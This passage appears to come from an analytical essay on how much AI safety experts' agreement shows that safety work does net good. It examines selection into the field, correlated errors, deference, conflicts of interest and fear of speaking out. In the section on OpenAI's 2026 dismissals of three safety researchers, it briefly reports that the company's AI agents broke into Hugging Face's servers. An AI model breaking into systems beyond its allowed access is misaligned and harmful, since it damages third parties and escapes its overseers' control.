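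These figures allow a rough comparison of the field's beliefs before and after study. Of the 118 respondents who now called themselves theists, atheists or agnostics, 85 were theists. Eleven of those theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and twelve of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. That implies about 86 believers before study and 85 after. The changes of mind almost cancelled out, so the large majority of believers was there from the beginning.

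The rates of change fit the selection explanation less well. About 14% of those who began as believers lost their belief (12 of 86), while about 34% of those who began as nonbelievers gained it (11 of 32). Someone could cite these rates as evidence that studying the arguments leads people towards theism. However, the survey covered only people who were still in the field, so it missed believers who lost their faith and moved to another subject, as well as nonbelievers who read the arguments, found them weak and never specialised. Including them would make the arguments look less persuasive.

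### The reply that study persuades people

A supporter of safety work can object that the comparison is unfair. Most people have some view about God before they study the philosophy of religion, but few have any view about AI safety before they first read about it. Many safety researchers began with other plans and changed them because they found the arguments convincing. If so, their agreement comes from study rather than from views they held before entering the field.

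Learning probably does matter more in AI safety than in the philosophy of religion, but the problem remains. In the model with sixty members, nobody has an opinion before looking into the subject, and every member joins because of what they learn. The field's agreement is still uninformative, because the people who learned the same things and were not convinced have left.

The evidence from the field's agreement depends on how often studying safety work persuades people. If only sixty people had ever studied it and it had convinced them all, the ratio in the model would be 1.5⁶⁰, or about 37 billion. If 150 people had studied it and it had convinced sixty of them, those sixty would give equally sincere accounts of changing their minds, but the evidence would favour the opposite conclusion.

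### Familiarity and concern among AI researchers

AI researchers who know more about AI safety tend to worry more about AI, which could mean that studying safety persuades people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

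Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The idea is that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. The better respondents knew it, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

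Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI Impacts' much larger survey, where respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The researchers had considered whether people unused to small probabilities might exaggerate them, but in that case respondents with more practice should have given lower figures.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and this alone could make scepticism more common among those who haven't studied it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others study AI safety, and nobody changes their mind, then 60 of the 140 who study it (43%) will be worried, compared with 140 of the 860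 who don't (16%).

Now suppose that 16% of the researchers are worried at the start and that 140 of all the researchers, chosen at random, study AI safety. About 23 of the 140 are already worried. If studying it persuades another 37, the final numbers are exactly the same as before. We cannot distinguish these two histories using a survey that questions people only once.

It is also unclear which kind of knowledge should count. In the same AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ideas from ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could reverse Field's argument and say that worry about AI comes from knowing too little about how it works.

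A small experiment in Field's survey tested persuasion more directly. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages, including one by Stuart Russell, warned about dangerous technology. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that the readings had any effect.

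Random assignment means that worried people couldn't choose the more worrying passages, so this experiment is better evidence about learning than any correlation. It counts a little against the idea that the arguments quickly persuade people. However, only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading a passage for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute for months of study.

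Even if study makes people more worried, these results are about risk, and a person can think AI is extremely dangerous without thinking that safety work helps. One of Field's nine statements was about safety work itself: "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". Only 17% agreed. The table compares the average answers to this statement and the one about overstated risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

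| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups disagreed sharply about the risks but hardly at all about whether safety work wastes time. The survey included at most ten safety researchers, so the small differences in the second row mean very little. Still, it gives no sign that the people most worried about AI also think most highly of safety work. The second statement also does not directly address backfire, since a person can reject it and still think that safety work makes the long-run future worse.

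### AI researchers in general

For the consensus argument, AI researchers in general are a better sample than safety specialists, because most of them did not enter their field out of support for safety work. Someone who looks into AI safety, decides that it does harm and goes back to computer vision is still an AI researcher, and AI Impacts could still survey them. Polling the wider field is therefore closer to polling everyone who looked into safety work, including those who decided against it.

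The drawback is that only about a tenth of AI Impacts' respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Counting only their answers would give a better-informed sample, but it would bring back the selection problem, because these respondents chose to think about the subject.

AI researchers are also selected, but for being comfortable with building AI. Someone who expects the technology to end in disaster has a good reason to choose another career. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. One would expect this from a group selected that way, although the evidence could also support their view.

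The philosophy of religion has a parallel here too. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that philosophers at large are no more neutral than philosophers of religion, because religious students are less likely to continue in philosophy if they find its courses hostile to religion. The essay offers no data on how many students this puts off, but the mechanism is plausible, so the wider profession is not necessarily an unbiased judge of the specialists.

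Being comfortable with AI could bias researchers' opinions of safety work in either direction. People who think AI is safe see less need to make it safer, so the 70% who wanted society to prioritize safety research more are somewhat stronger evidence for it than the same majority among safety specialists would be. But the same selection removes some of the people most likely to think that safety work backfires. Someone who believes that nobody should build advanced AI, and that safety research mainly makes building it more acceptable, is unlikely to publish at an AI conference. And a researcher who thinks that safety work speeds up AI capabilities may count that as a benefit.

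Selection also makes it harder to interpret the rise in support for safety research across AI Impacts' surveys since 2016. The surveys drew separate samples of recent authors, so researchers may have changed their minds, or newcomers may have brought different opinions. These two changes can go in opposite directions. Bourget and Chalmers found that between 2009 and 2020, opinion in leading philosophy departments moved towards the view that some knowledge does not depend on experience, while the philosophers who answered both of their surveys moved slightly away from it.

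### Data that would separate selection from learning

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions at different times, so it can separate changes of mind from changes of membership. Among the philosophers who answered Bourget and Chalmers's survey in both years, the share who endorsed theism rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, while the share who favoured classical logic fell from 52.5% to 44.5%. But these people were already established philosophers in 2009, and most had chosen their specialities long before, so the panel cannot show what happened when they chose them.

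A useful panel on AI safety would have to start earlier. Researchers could ask everyone who enrols in an introductory course whether they think safety work has better long-run consequences than inaction, and ask again at the end of the course and a few years later. They would also have to follow the people who dropped out. If 100 students started out undecided and 60 came to favour safety work while 40 came to oppose it, the likelihood ratio in the model would be about 3,300, regardless of how many went on to work in the field. The initial questionnaire would matter because a course on AI safety probably attracts people who are already sympathetic.

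Random assignment would give stronger evidence about learning. A fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and compare the two groups' opinions some years later. Any lasting difference would have to come from the fellowship and what followed from it. The cause could still be either good arguments or several months among people who all believed the same thing, and only the arguments would give an outsider a reason to agree.

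Records of why people leave would fill the other gap. Employers and fellowships could ask everyone who resigns or turns down an offer for their reasons, and publish anonymous totals. A departure is evidence about the value of safety work if the person left because they think the work is harmful, but not if they left for better pay or to live nearer their family. Public resignations are a poor substitute for these records, because people who announce their reasons may differ a lot from those who leave quietly.

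## How shared sources and reasoning reduce the number of independent opinions

People who look into AI safety often read the same books, take the same introductory courses and ask each other for advice. If one of those sources is wrong about the value of safety work, many of these people will make the same mistake. Even a complete record of who joined the field and who declined would therefore not show how many of them reached their opinions independently.

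### The effective number of opinions

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much dependence between experts matters when they estimate the same unknown quantity. Each expert's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. When many estimates are averaged, the individual parts tend to cancel because some are too high and others too low, but the shared part remains however many experts there are.

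The correlation r between two people's errors measures how large the shared part is. If r is 0, one person's error reveals nothing about another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose that n people are equally accurate and that every pair has the same r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single estimate. For k independent people it would be 1/k times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n opinions are worth:

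effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. The February 2026 survey of safety leaders had 59 respondents. If r is 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 58 × 0.1 = 6.8, so their opinions are equivalent to 59/6.8, or about 8.7, independent ones.

| Respondents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
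| 1,329 | 1,329 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The second row uses the number of AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' question about safety research in 2023. At r = 0.1, surveying 1,329 people instead of 59 adds little more than one independent opinion.

Neither survey included a question about whether safety work is better than inaction, but suppose that all 59 leaders had said it was. Suppose also that each leader's opinion is formed from a normally distributed signal and has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on its own. The likelihood ratio for the whole group is then 1.5 raised to the effective number. Fifty-nine independent opinions would give a ratio of about 25 billion. At r = 0.1 the ratio is about 34, and at r = 0.3 it is about 3.7, just short of the 4 needed to raise a credence of 0.2 to one half.

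At r = 0.3, even an unlimited number of respondents would give only about 3.9, and no number can reach 4 if r is above roughly 0.29. Reaching the 12 required when backfire is three times as bad as success is good would take an r below about 0.16. For someone with a credal set, one function in it that combines a credence of 0.2 with an r of 0.3 is enough to block the preference for safety work.

One person whose errors are unrelated to the group's can therefore matter a lot. At r = 0.3, the 59 leaders count as 3.2 independent opinions and the outsider counts as one. An outsider who agrees with them raises the ratio from 3.7 to 5.5, and one who disagrees lowers it to about 2.4.

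The formula can give too high an effective number when people give yes-or-no answers. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the 59 people judge separately, each favouring safety work with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and a 1% chance that they all repeat one person's opinion. The correlation is only 0.01, so the formula gives an effective number of about 37. Yet if all 59 favour safety work, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, because people judging separately would almost never be unanimous, which makes it almost certain that they are repeating one opinion. In this example, a vote of 45 to 14 would be much stronger evidence for safety work, with a ratio of about 290,000, because the dissent would show that they had judged separately.

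### How large the correlation might be

Nobody knows r, the correlation between people's errors, for opinions about the long-run value of safety work. The obvious way to measure it is to compare past errors, but nobody has observed the outcomes these opinions are about. Near-term forecasts give only a hint. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, so two quite different groups shared an error.

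*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures from other fields. In one study, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast its annual advertising pages, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Studies of economic modelling found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, and studies of medicine 0.76 to 0.79. These figures probably overstate r, because they are correlations between people's judgements, not between their errors. Two excellent forecasters will often agree because both are usually right.

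An estimate could also start from what makes people agree. In Broomell and Budescu's model, two judges each weight and combine several pieces of information, with some random error. Their judgements are more correlated if the pieces of information are correlated or the judges weight them similarly, and less correlated if the random error is larger. Suppose two judges use the same information with the same weights, and random error adds a quarter to the variance of their judgements. The correlation between their judgements is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. It would be 0 if they relied on entirely unrelated information.

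Researchers could apply this to AI safety by asking people which arguments, books and colleagues shaped their opinion, and how much each mattered. They could also ask well-placed observers to estimate the correlation directly. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that training in a method of assessing correlations improves people's estimates somewhat, and that averaging the results of several methods can help too. Neither approach would be precise, but even a rough estimate would be useful, because an r of 0.05 has very different consequences from an r of 0.5.

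### Whether a follower's opinion adds anything

Philosophers disagree about how much to discount people who hold a belief because somebody else does. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), argues that the number of people who hold a belief is weak evidence for it unless they reached it independently. Kelly's example is the old argument that God exists because nearly everyone believes it. Even if nearly everyone did, most would have learned the belief from each other or from common sources, so the agreement of a handful of people who reached it separately might be better evidence than the agreement of millions who did not. Similarly, if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high, there would be more Muslims today, but the case for Islam would be no stronger.

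Kelly also discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation about philosophers of his own generation. Nearly all who trained at Oxford believed in an important distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on the world, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Kelly concludes that a student's belief adds no evidence to the teacher's if the student holds it because the teacher does. The student may still be reliable, and may even be right more often for following a good teacher.

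The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 to the traditional view that a follower's agreement adds no evidence, because followers usually exercise some judgement. They may check the claim, or at least check that the person making it is trustworthy. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, defends the traditional view but accommodates Lackey's point. On Barnett's account, whether agreement adds evidence depends on whether an onlooker could have predicted it. Chad's answer in a logic exam adds nothing to Beth's if he was certain to copy it, but it adds something if he might have caught a mistake.

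Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad copies her answer but has a 50% chance of spotting an error if there is one. Beth's answer alone justifies a credence of about 0.83. If Chad never changes a correct answer, his agreement raises that to 10/11, or about 0.91. Agreement from a student as reliable as Beth who worked alone would instead raise it from 0.83 to about 0.96. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, Chad's agreement counts as 0.43 of an independent opinion.

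People can be dependent in Barnett's sense without meeting. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time. If none of them can misapply the method, they are certain to agree, and their shared verdict is no stronger as evidence than one person's. Two researchers on different continents who both favour safety work because they apply the same argument to the same facts are dependent in a similar way.

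Many people in AI safety say that an argument convinced them, and most probably did not copy anyone blindly. Barnett's test compares how likely the argument would have been to convince them if it was good with how likely it would have been if it was bad. If a good case for safety work convinces 90% of the people who study it and a bad one convinces 60%, each convert gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a charismatic teacher would convince 90% whether the case is good or bad, the ratio is 1.

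### Deference within the AI safety community

The economist Philip Trammell has considered when members of the effective altruism movement should trust its unusual beliefs. Many people in AI safety come from this movement. Trammell's answer depends on how members came to hold a belief. If they started out with ordinary opinions and changed them after doing research, outsiders who know this should move their own opinions towards the members' view. If members held the unusual opinion from the beginning, the fact that they hold it now is weak evidence for it.

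In Trammell's example, half of a population are sceptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. One person does research that has a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 1/6, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 80% chance of finding nothing useful. That person ends up at 1/2. An observer who does not know where the researcher started will think it eight times as likely that the researcher is an enthusiast who found nothing useful as a sceptic who found good evidence, and will raise their own credence by only 1/54. An observer who knows that the researcher started as a sceptic will raise it by 1/6, nine times as much.

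This is a reason to give some weight to AI safety researchers who started out unconvinced. But if one sceptic did the research and fifty colleagues then changed their minds on that person's word, all fifty-one have moved a long way from an ordinary starting point because of one piece of research. Any account of how each person reached their opinion therefore has to include whose work they relied on.

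People do not always say where their opinions came from. The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recalls that in 2016 he would have given a long chain of reasoning about the design of AI systems to justify working on decision theory. He now wishes he had said that he was working on it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, was. Benson-Tilsen thinks Yudkowsky's influence led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI, and calls this a correlated failure caused by deference. He accepts that nobody can investigate everything for themselves, but suggests that people who defer should say so. Listeners would then know when they were hearing Yudkowsky's opinion again, and could ask whether Yudkowsky was right.

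The AI researcher Wei Dai replied that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied these strategic questions themselves, and that some of Yudkowsky's mistakes were visible at the time. Both agree that people deferred too much. Their example is especially relevant because it concerns which kinds of safety work are worth doing, and people in a field can share a mistake about that even if they are highly skilled at the work.

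Deference can be sensible for each person and still make the group's agreement less informative. In a 2017 defence of epistemic modesty, Gregory Lewis argued that people should usually adopt the balance of expert opinion and give their own impressions little special weight. A commenter later simulated people taking turns to guess a cow's weight, each combining their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. Individual guesses were most accurate when people gave that average about 78% weight, but the more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd as a whole approached the right answer.

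Lewis's position allows people to keep investigating an impression that they do not fully believe. A survey could therefore ask respondents both what their own study of safety work suggests and what they believe after taking everyone else's opinions into account. The first answer would be better evidence for an outsider, since the second already includes other respondents' opinions and would count them twice.

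Modesty also does not automatically favour the AI safety community's opinion. Lewis doubts the judgement of the rationalist community, an online movement that is devoted to better reasoning and overlaps heavily with AI safety. He says specialists are usually unimpressed by its answers on subjects such as consciousness and free will, although he credits it with one big success, on AI.

### The reading list for the 2026 leaders' meeting

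As soon as the organisers published the survey of safety leaders, people argued about whether the respondents' opinions were independent. One critic complained of an echo chamber, in which the organisers invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, put memos by prominent members of that cluster on the reading list, then polled the attendees and reported that leaders in the field agreed. Several widely read memos argued for more work on preventing humans from using AI to seize power, which was the survey's most popular priority. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

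One of the organisers accepted that the guests were selected for their views, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk. The organiser also agreed that some talks and memos stressed human power grabs, and that some people answered after reading them, but thought the critic exaggerated their influence. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Memos on the dangers of AI that obeys its users did very well, and some of the highlighted memos did less well. The organiser thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but did not have complete data.

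The votes do not show whether the memos persuaded readers, since a memo can also be popular because readers already agreed with it. If the organisers recorded when each person answered and first opened the memos, they could compare the answers of people who had already read the memos with those of people who had not. A large difference would support the critic, although the keenest readers may have held different opinions to begin with. If there was no difference, the attendees could still have learned the same ideas from the same people years earlier.

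The memos may have influenced people, but they did not simply make them more favourable to safety work. A reading list that stressed the danger of AI obeying people with bad aims would have shown readers a reason to doubt one kind of safety work while promoting another.

Another commenter listed five clusters of opinion that the critic might have had in mind, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers and people at the AI company Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The range of groups matters because agreement between rivals can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent people. Barnett imagines two contrarians who are each right five times in six but disagree a third of the time, the most their accuracy allows. They are never both wrong, so whenever they agree, they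 must be right. Agreement between real rivals is less reliable, but if campaigners for a pause and researchers at an AI company both endorsed a project, their agreement would be better evidence for it than agreement between two people from the same office. This advantage disappears if the rivals disagree only about which safety work to do and all assume that some of it is better than nothing.

### Backfire routes that everyone has missed

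A group's errors can be nearly independent on one question and highly correlated on another. Suppose r is 0.05 when the 59 leaders predict how fast AI will improve, and 0.5 when they judge the long-run value of safety work. Their answers would then be equivalent to about 15 independent opinions on the first question and about 2 on the second.

DiGiovanni gives a reason to expect judgements about long-run value to be highly correlated. People can weigh only the possibilities that have occurred to them, and these are not a random sample, because they depend on what people find interesting, whom they talk to and what they happen to read. DiGiovanni adds that in communities such as effective altruism, the founders' interests shape what later members think about, and ideas spread because others have already taken them up. If no one in such a community has thought of a particular way that safety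 work could backfire, every member's estimate is too high for the same reason.

A survey of the community could not reveal an omission that all its members share. The spread of answers shows how much respondents' individual errors differ, but if they have all missed the same danger, every answer shifts by a similar amount and the spread is the same as if they had missed nothing.

A community could have overlooked ways in which its work does good as well as ways in which it does harm, and DiGiovanni argues that nobody knows which way the bias runs. Shared omissions therefore make the community's agreement weaker evidence, but they are not in themselves evidence that safety work does harm.

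Ben West, who has been involved in effective altruism for more than a decade, doubts that the community has missed so many important considerations. In the July 2026 question-and-answer thread by Tremlett and DiGiovanni, West said that discussions at the movement's conferences today feel like a more precise version of those in 2016. One of DiGiovanni's examples of an overlooked danger was that warning people about powerful AI might encourage them to build it. West replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this kind of hazard in 2011, and that someone at a 2015 conference had used it to argue that a leading AI safety organisation did more harm than good. People had therefore known about the danger but misjudged its size. If the list of important considerations has barely changed in ten years, the community may already have found most of them. West acknowledged that the community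 might also be bad at finding them, or that the next big surprise might not have come yet.

DiGiovanni answered that many of these were cases of coarse awareness. People knew vaguely that their work could backfire, but gave this too little weight because they had not pictured the particular chain of events. If so, a list of headings can stay stable while people make large errors about what falls under each one, and those who learned the headings from the same sources may have made the same errors.

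Another participant thought such a young movement was the wrong place to look for examples. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while searching for eternal life, and could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. West found such historical examples less compelling than they first appear, partly because research on the lasting effects of past events tends to find weaker effects than people imagine. But West agreed that a lack of examples so far does not rule out future ones.

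West's observation is some evidence against large gaps, but we would also expect a stable list from people who keep learning from each other. A better test would be to ask separate groups to list the ways safety work could backfire and then compare their lists, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. If safety researchers listed 20 routes and historians of technology listed 15, with 12 on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15/12 = 25, and the two groups together would have found 23 of them. If only 3 routes were on both lists, the estimate would be 100, and the groups would have found 32. The method assumes that the groups work independently and that every route is equally easy to think of. If the groups had read the same books, or if some routes were hard for anyone to imagine, the lists would overlap too much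 and the estimate would be too low.

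## Conflicts of interest and exclusion that serves one's own cause

Two groups that list the ways safety work could backfire may leave out the same items because neither wants to find them. People who earn a living from safety work have a reason to believe that it does good, and anyone who has come to doubt it may have a reason to keep quiet. Both incentives make the experts' agreement weaker evidence. The person deciding which probability functions to exclude may also have a conflict of interest. If they already plan to work on AI safety or fund it, they have a reason to dismiss as unreasonable any function that puts a lot of weight on backfire, even if every expert is impartial and candid.

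### What the experts stand to gain or lose

AI safety specialists can have salaries, grants and shares in AI companies at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Safety researchers at a company also depend on it for computing power. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a team that Jan Leike co-led, but he complained when he resigned that the team was struggling to get it. OpenAI closed the team within days.

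Researchers also have a stake in their careers, even if they could earn more elsewhere. Someone who concludes after ten years that their research did harm may lose their reputation, many of their friends and the belief that they spent the time well.

Someone who does AI safety work and owns shares in an AI company has a reason to think its products are safe, while someone who does such work at a charity that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe has a reason to think one is likely. But both have a reason to think that their own safety work does more good than harm, so their disagreement about the danger does not show that their biases about the value of the work cancel out.

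### Who paid for the surveys

People who measure expert opinion can also have conflicts of interest. Grace and colleagues disclose that their surveys of AI researchers received funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also fund AI safety work. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds.

Some critics suspect that this influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He complained that many questions were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to destroy humanity, and that some required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because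 the survey's questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that AI Impacts did not recruit from the main conferences on AI and ethics.

AI Impacts took several precautions. Its researchers asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, so that confusing questions could be found and fixed. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. The researchers also published the anonymised data and all the questions, so a suspicious reader can redo the analysis. Grace points out that much of the money went to respondents. It would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a funder.

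These are good safeguards against distorted answers, but they do less to ensure that a survey includes questions its funder would rather not ask. A foundation that pays for safety work has little reason to commission a survey on whether that work does net harm. But funding probably isn't the only reason nobody has run one, since O'Donovan and colleagues, who criticise AI Impacts' approach, did not ask about net harm either. Dietterich's complaint barely applies to the question about safety research, which did not tell respondents to assume anything about future machines.

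### Measured effects in medicine

Nobody appears to have measured how much a stake in AI safety changes people's opinion of it, but medical researchers have studied sponsorship for decades. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

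Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (moderate-quality evidence) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (low-quality evidence). Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard measures of method, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment), so poor methods did not explain the difference. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, which suggests that some of the bias entered when researchers interpreted the data.

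*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a newer study, found a similar pattern in 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Part of this gap could arise because companies fund trials of the products they most expect to succeed.

Sponsorship doesn't always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in the animal studies that industry had not sponsored. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

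How much such a bias weakens expert testimony depends on how the bias works. Suppose disinterested experts endorse a good project with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3, so that an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If a financial stake multiplies both probabilities by 1.34, the ratio is still 2. If the stake instead turns 28% of unfavourable verdicts into favourable ones, the probabilities rise to about 0.71 and 0.50, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. If half of all projects are good, endorsements become 1.34 times as common in both cases, so Cochrane's figure is consistent with either. Ten independent endorsements would multiply the odds that a project is good by 1,024 in the first case and by about 37 in the second.

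Practitioners can also overrate their own work even when no sponsor is involved. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (2017) reviewed 48 studies in which 13,011 clinicians estimated the benefits or harms of medical procedures. A majority of participants estimated correctly for only 3 of 28 benefits and 9 of 69 harms. The table shows how often a majority erred in the same direction, where the studies reported this.

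| | Most overestimated it | Most underestimated it | Outcomes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Harm | 3 | 20 | 58 |

These errors may come from ignorance rather than self-interest, and the figures don't show which. Either way, the errors make it risky to assume that people see the harms of their own work clearly. Clinicians also have an advantage over safety researchers, because they can look up trials that measured the harms.

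### Doubts that people keep to themselves

Some experts may have doubts about safety work that they do not feel free to express, and a recent dispute shows what can discourage them. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. That summer, the company's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the incident.

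OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected the three of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside researcher. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

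The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, which was part of the job. Wang says the company cited repeated access to an executive's email, and that Wang had asked it to remove that access almost a year earlier. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

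The public evidence does not settle who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues may now be more careful about what they say. Korbak reports hearing from some who are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worries staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is really going on. Both are in dispute with the company, so they are not neutral witnesses. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their call for an open culture, but the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would say this whether or not it meant it.

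Fear weakens the consensus argument by making public agreement less informative. Suppose each member of a twenty-person safety team has a 0.6 probability of privately favouring the team's work if it is good and a 0.4 probability if it is bad. Suppose also that some who doubt the work endorse it publicly to protect their jobs. The table shows how strongly unanimous public endorsement supports the claim that the work is good.

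| Share of doubters who endorse the work anyway | Likelihood ratio of one endorsement | Likelihood ratio of twenty | Endorsements that one open objection cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | about 3,300 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.14 | about 14 | about 3 |
| 90% | 1.02 | about 1.5 | about 19 |

In this model, only a doubter would openly object, so an open objection keeps its full weight as evidence. If an outsider's credal set includes a function that matches the last row, even unanimous agreement among the team will barely change that function's credence.

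The three researchers wanted more caution about AI. If people like them fall silent, AI company staff will seem less worried about AI than they are, but that alone would not make safety work look better than it is. The doubts that matter here are about safety work itself, such as the suspicion that a company's safety team mainly helps it sell dangerous systems. But an employee who voices that suspicion in public criticises their employer at least as sharply as the three researchers did.

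Some people have spoken out. Before the dismissals, Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Wang and 1,385 other people had signed a petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading companies.

Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to conform, but people in a small field may fear that their answers will identify them. Pollsters can address this with a method called randomised response. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads say yes to the question "Does your field's work do more harm than good?" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 55% of respondents say yes, about 50% did so because they got heads. The other 5% are doubters from the half who answered truthfully, so about 10% of all respondents are doubters, and no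 individual answer reveals who they are.

### Excluding functions that threaten one's own plans

A person can misuse experts' opinions even when the experts are candid and impartial. Someone who wants to fund a safety project may, in complete sincerity, look for reasons to exclude the probability functions that count against it while accepting the others without much scrutiny.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments on this kind of self-serving judgement. In one, participants played the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same case materials, but those playing the injured motorcyclist gave a higher figure for a fair settlement than those playing the driver. These differences made the two sides less likely to settle. The bias shrank when participants learned which side they were on only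 after reading the materials. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also found self-serving judgements of fairness in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

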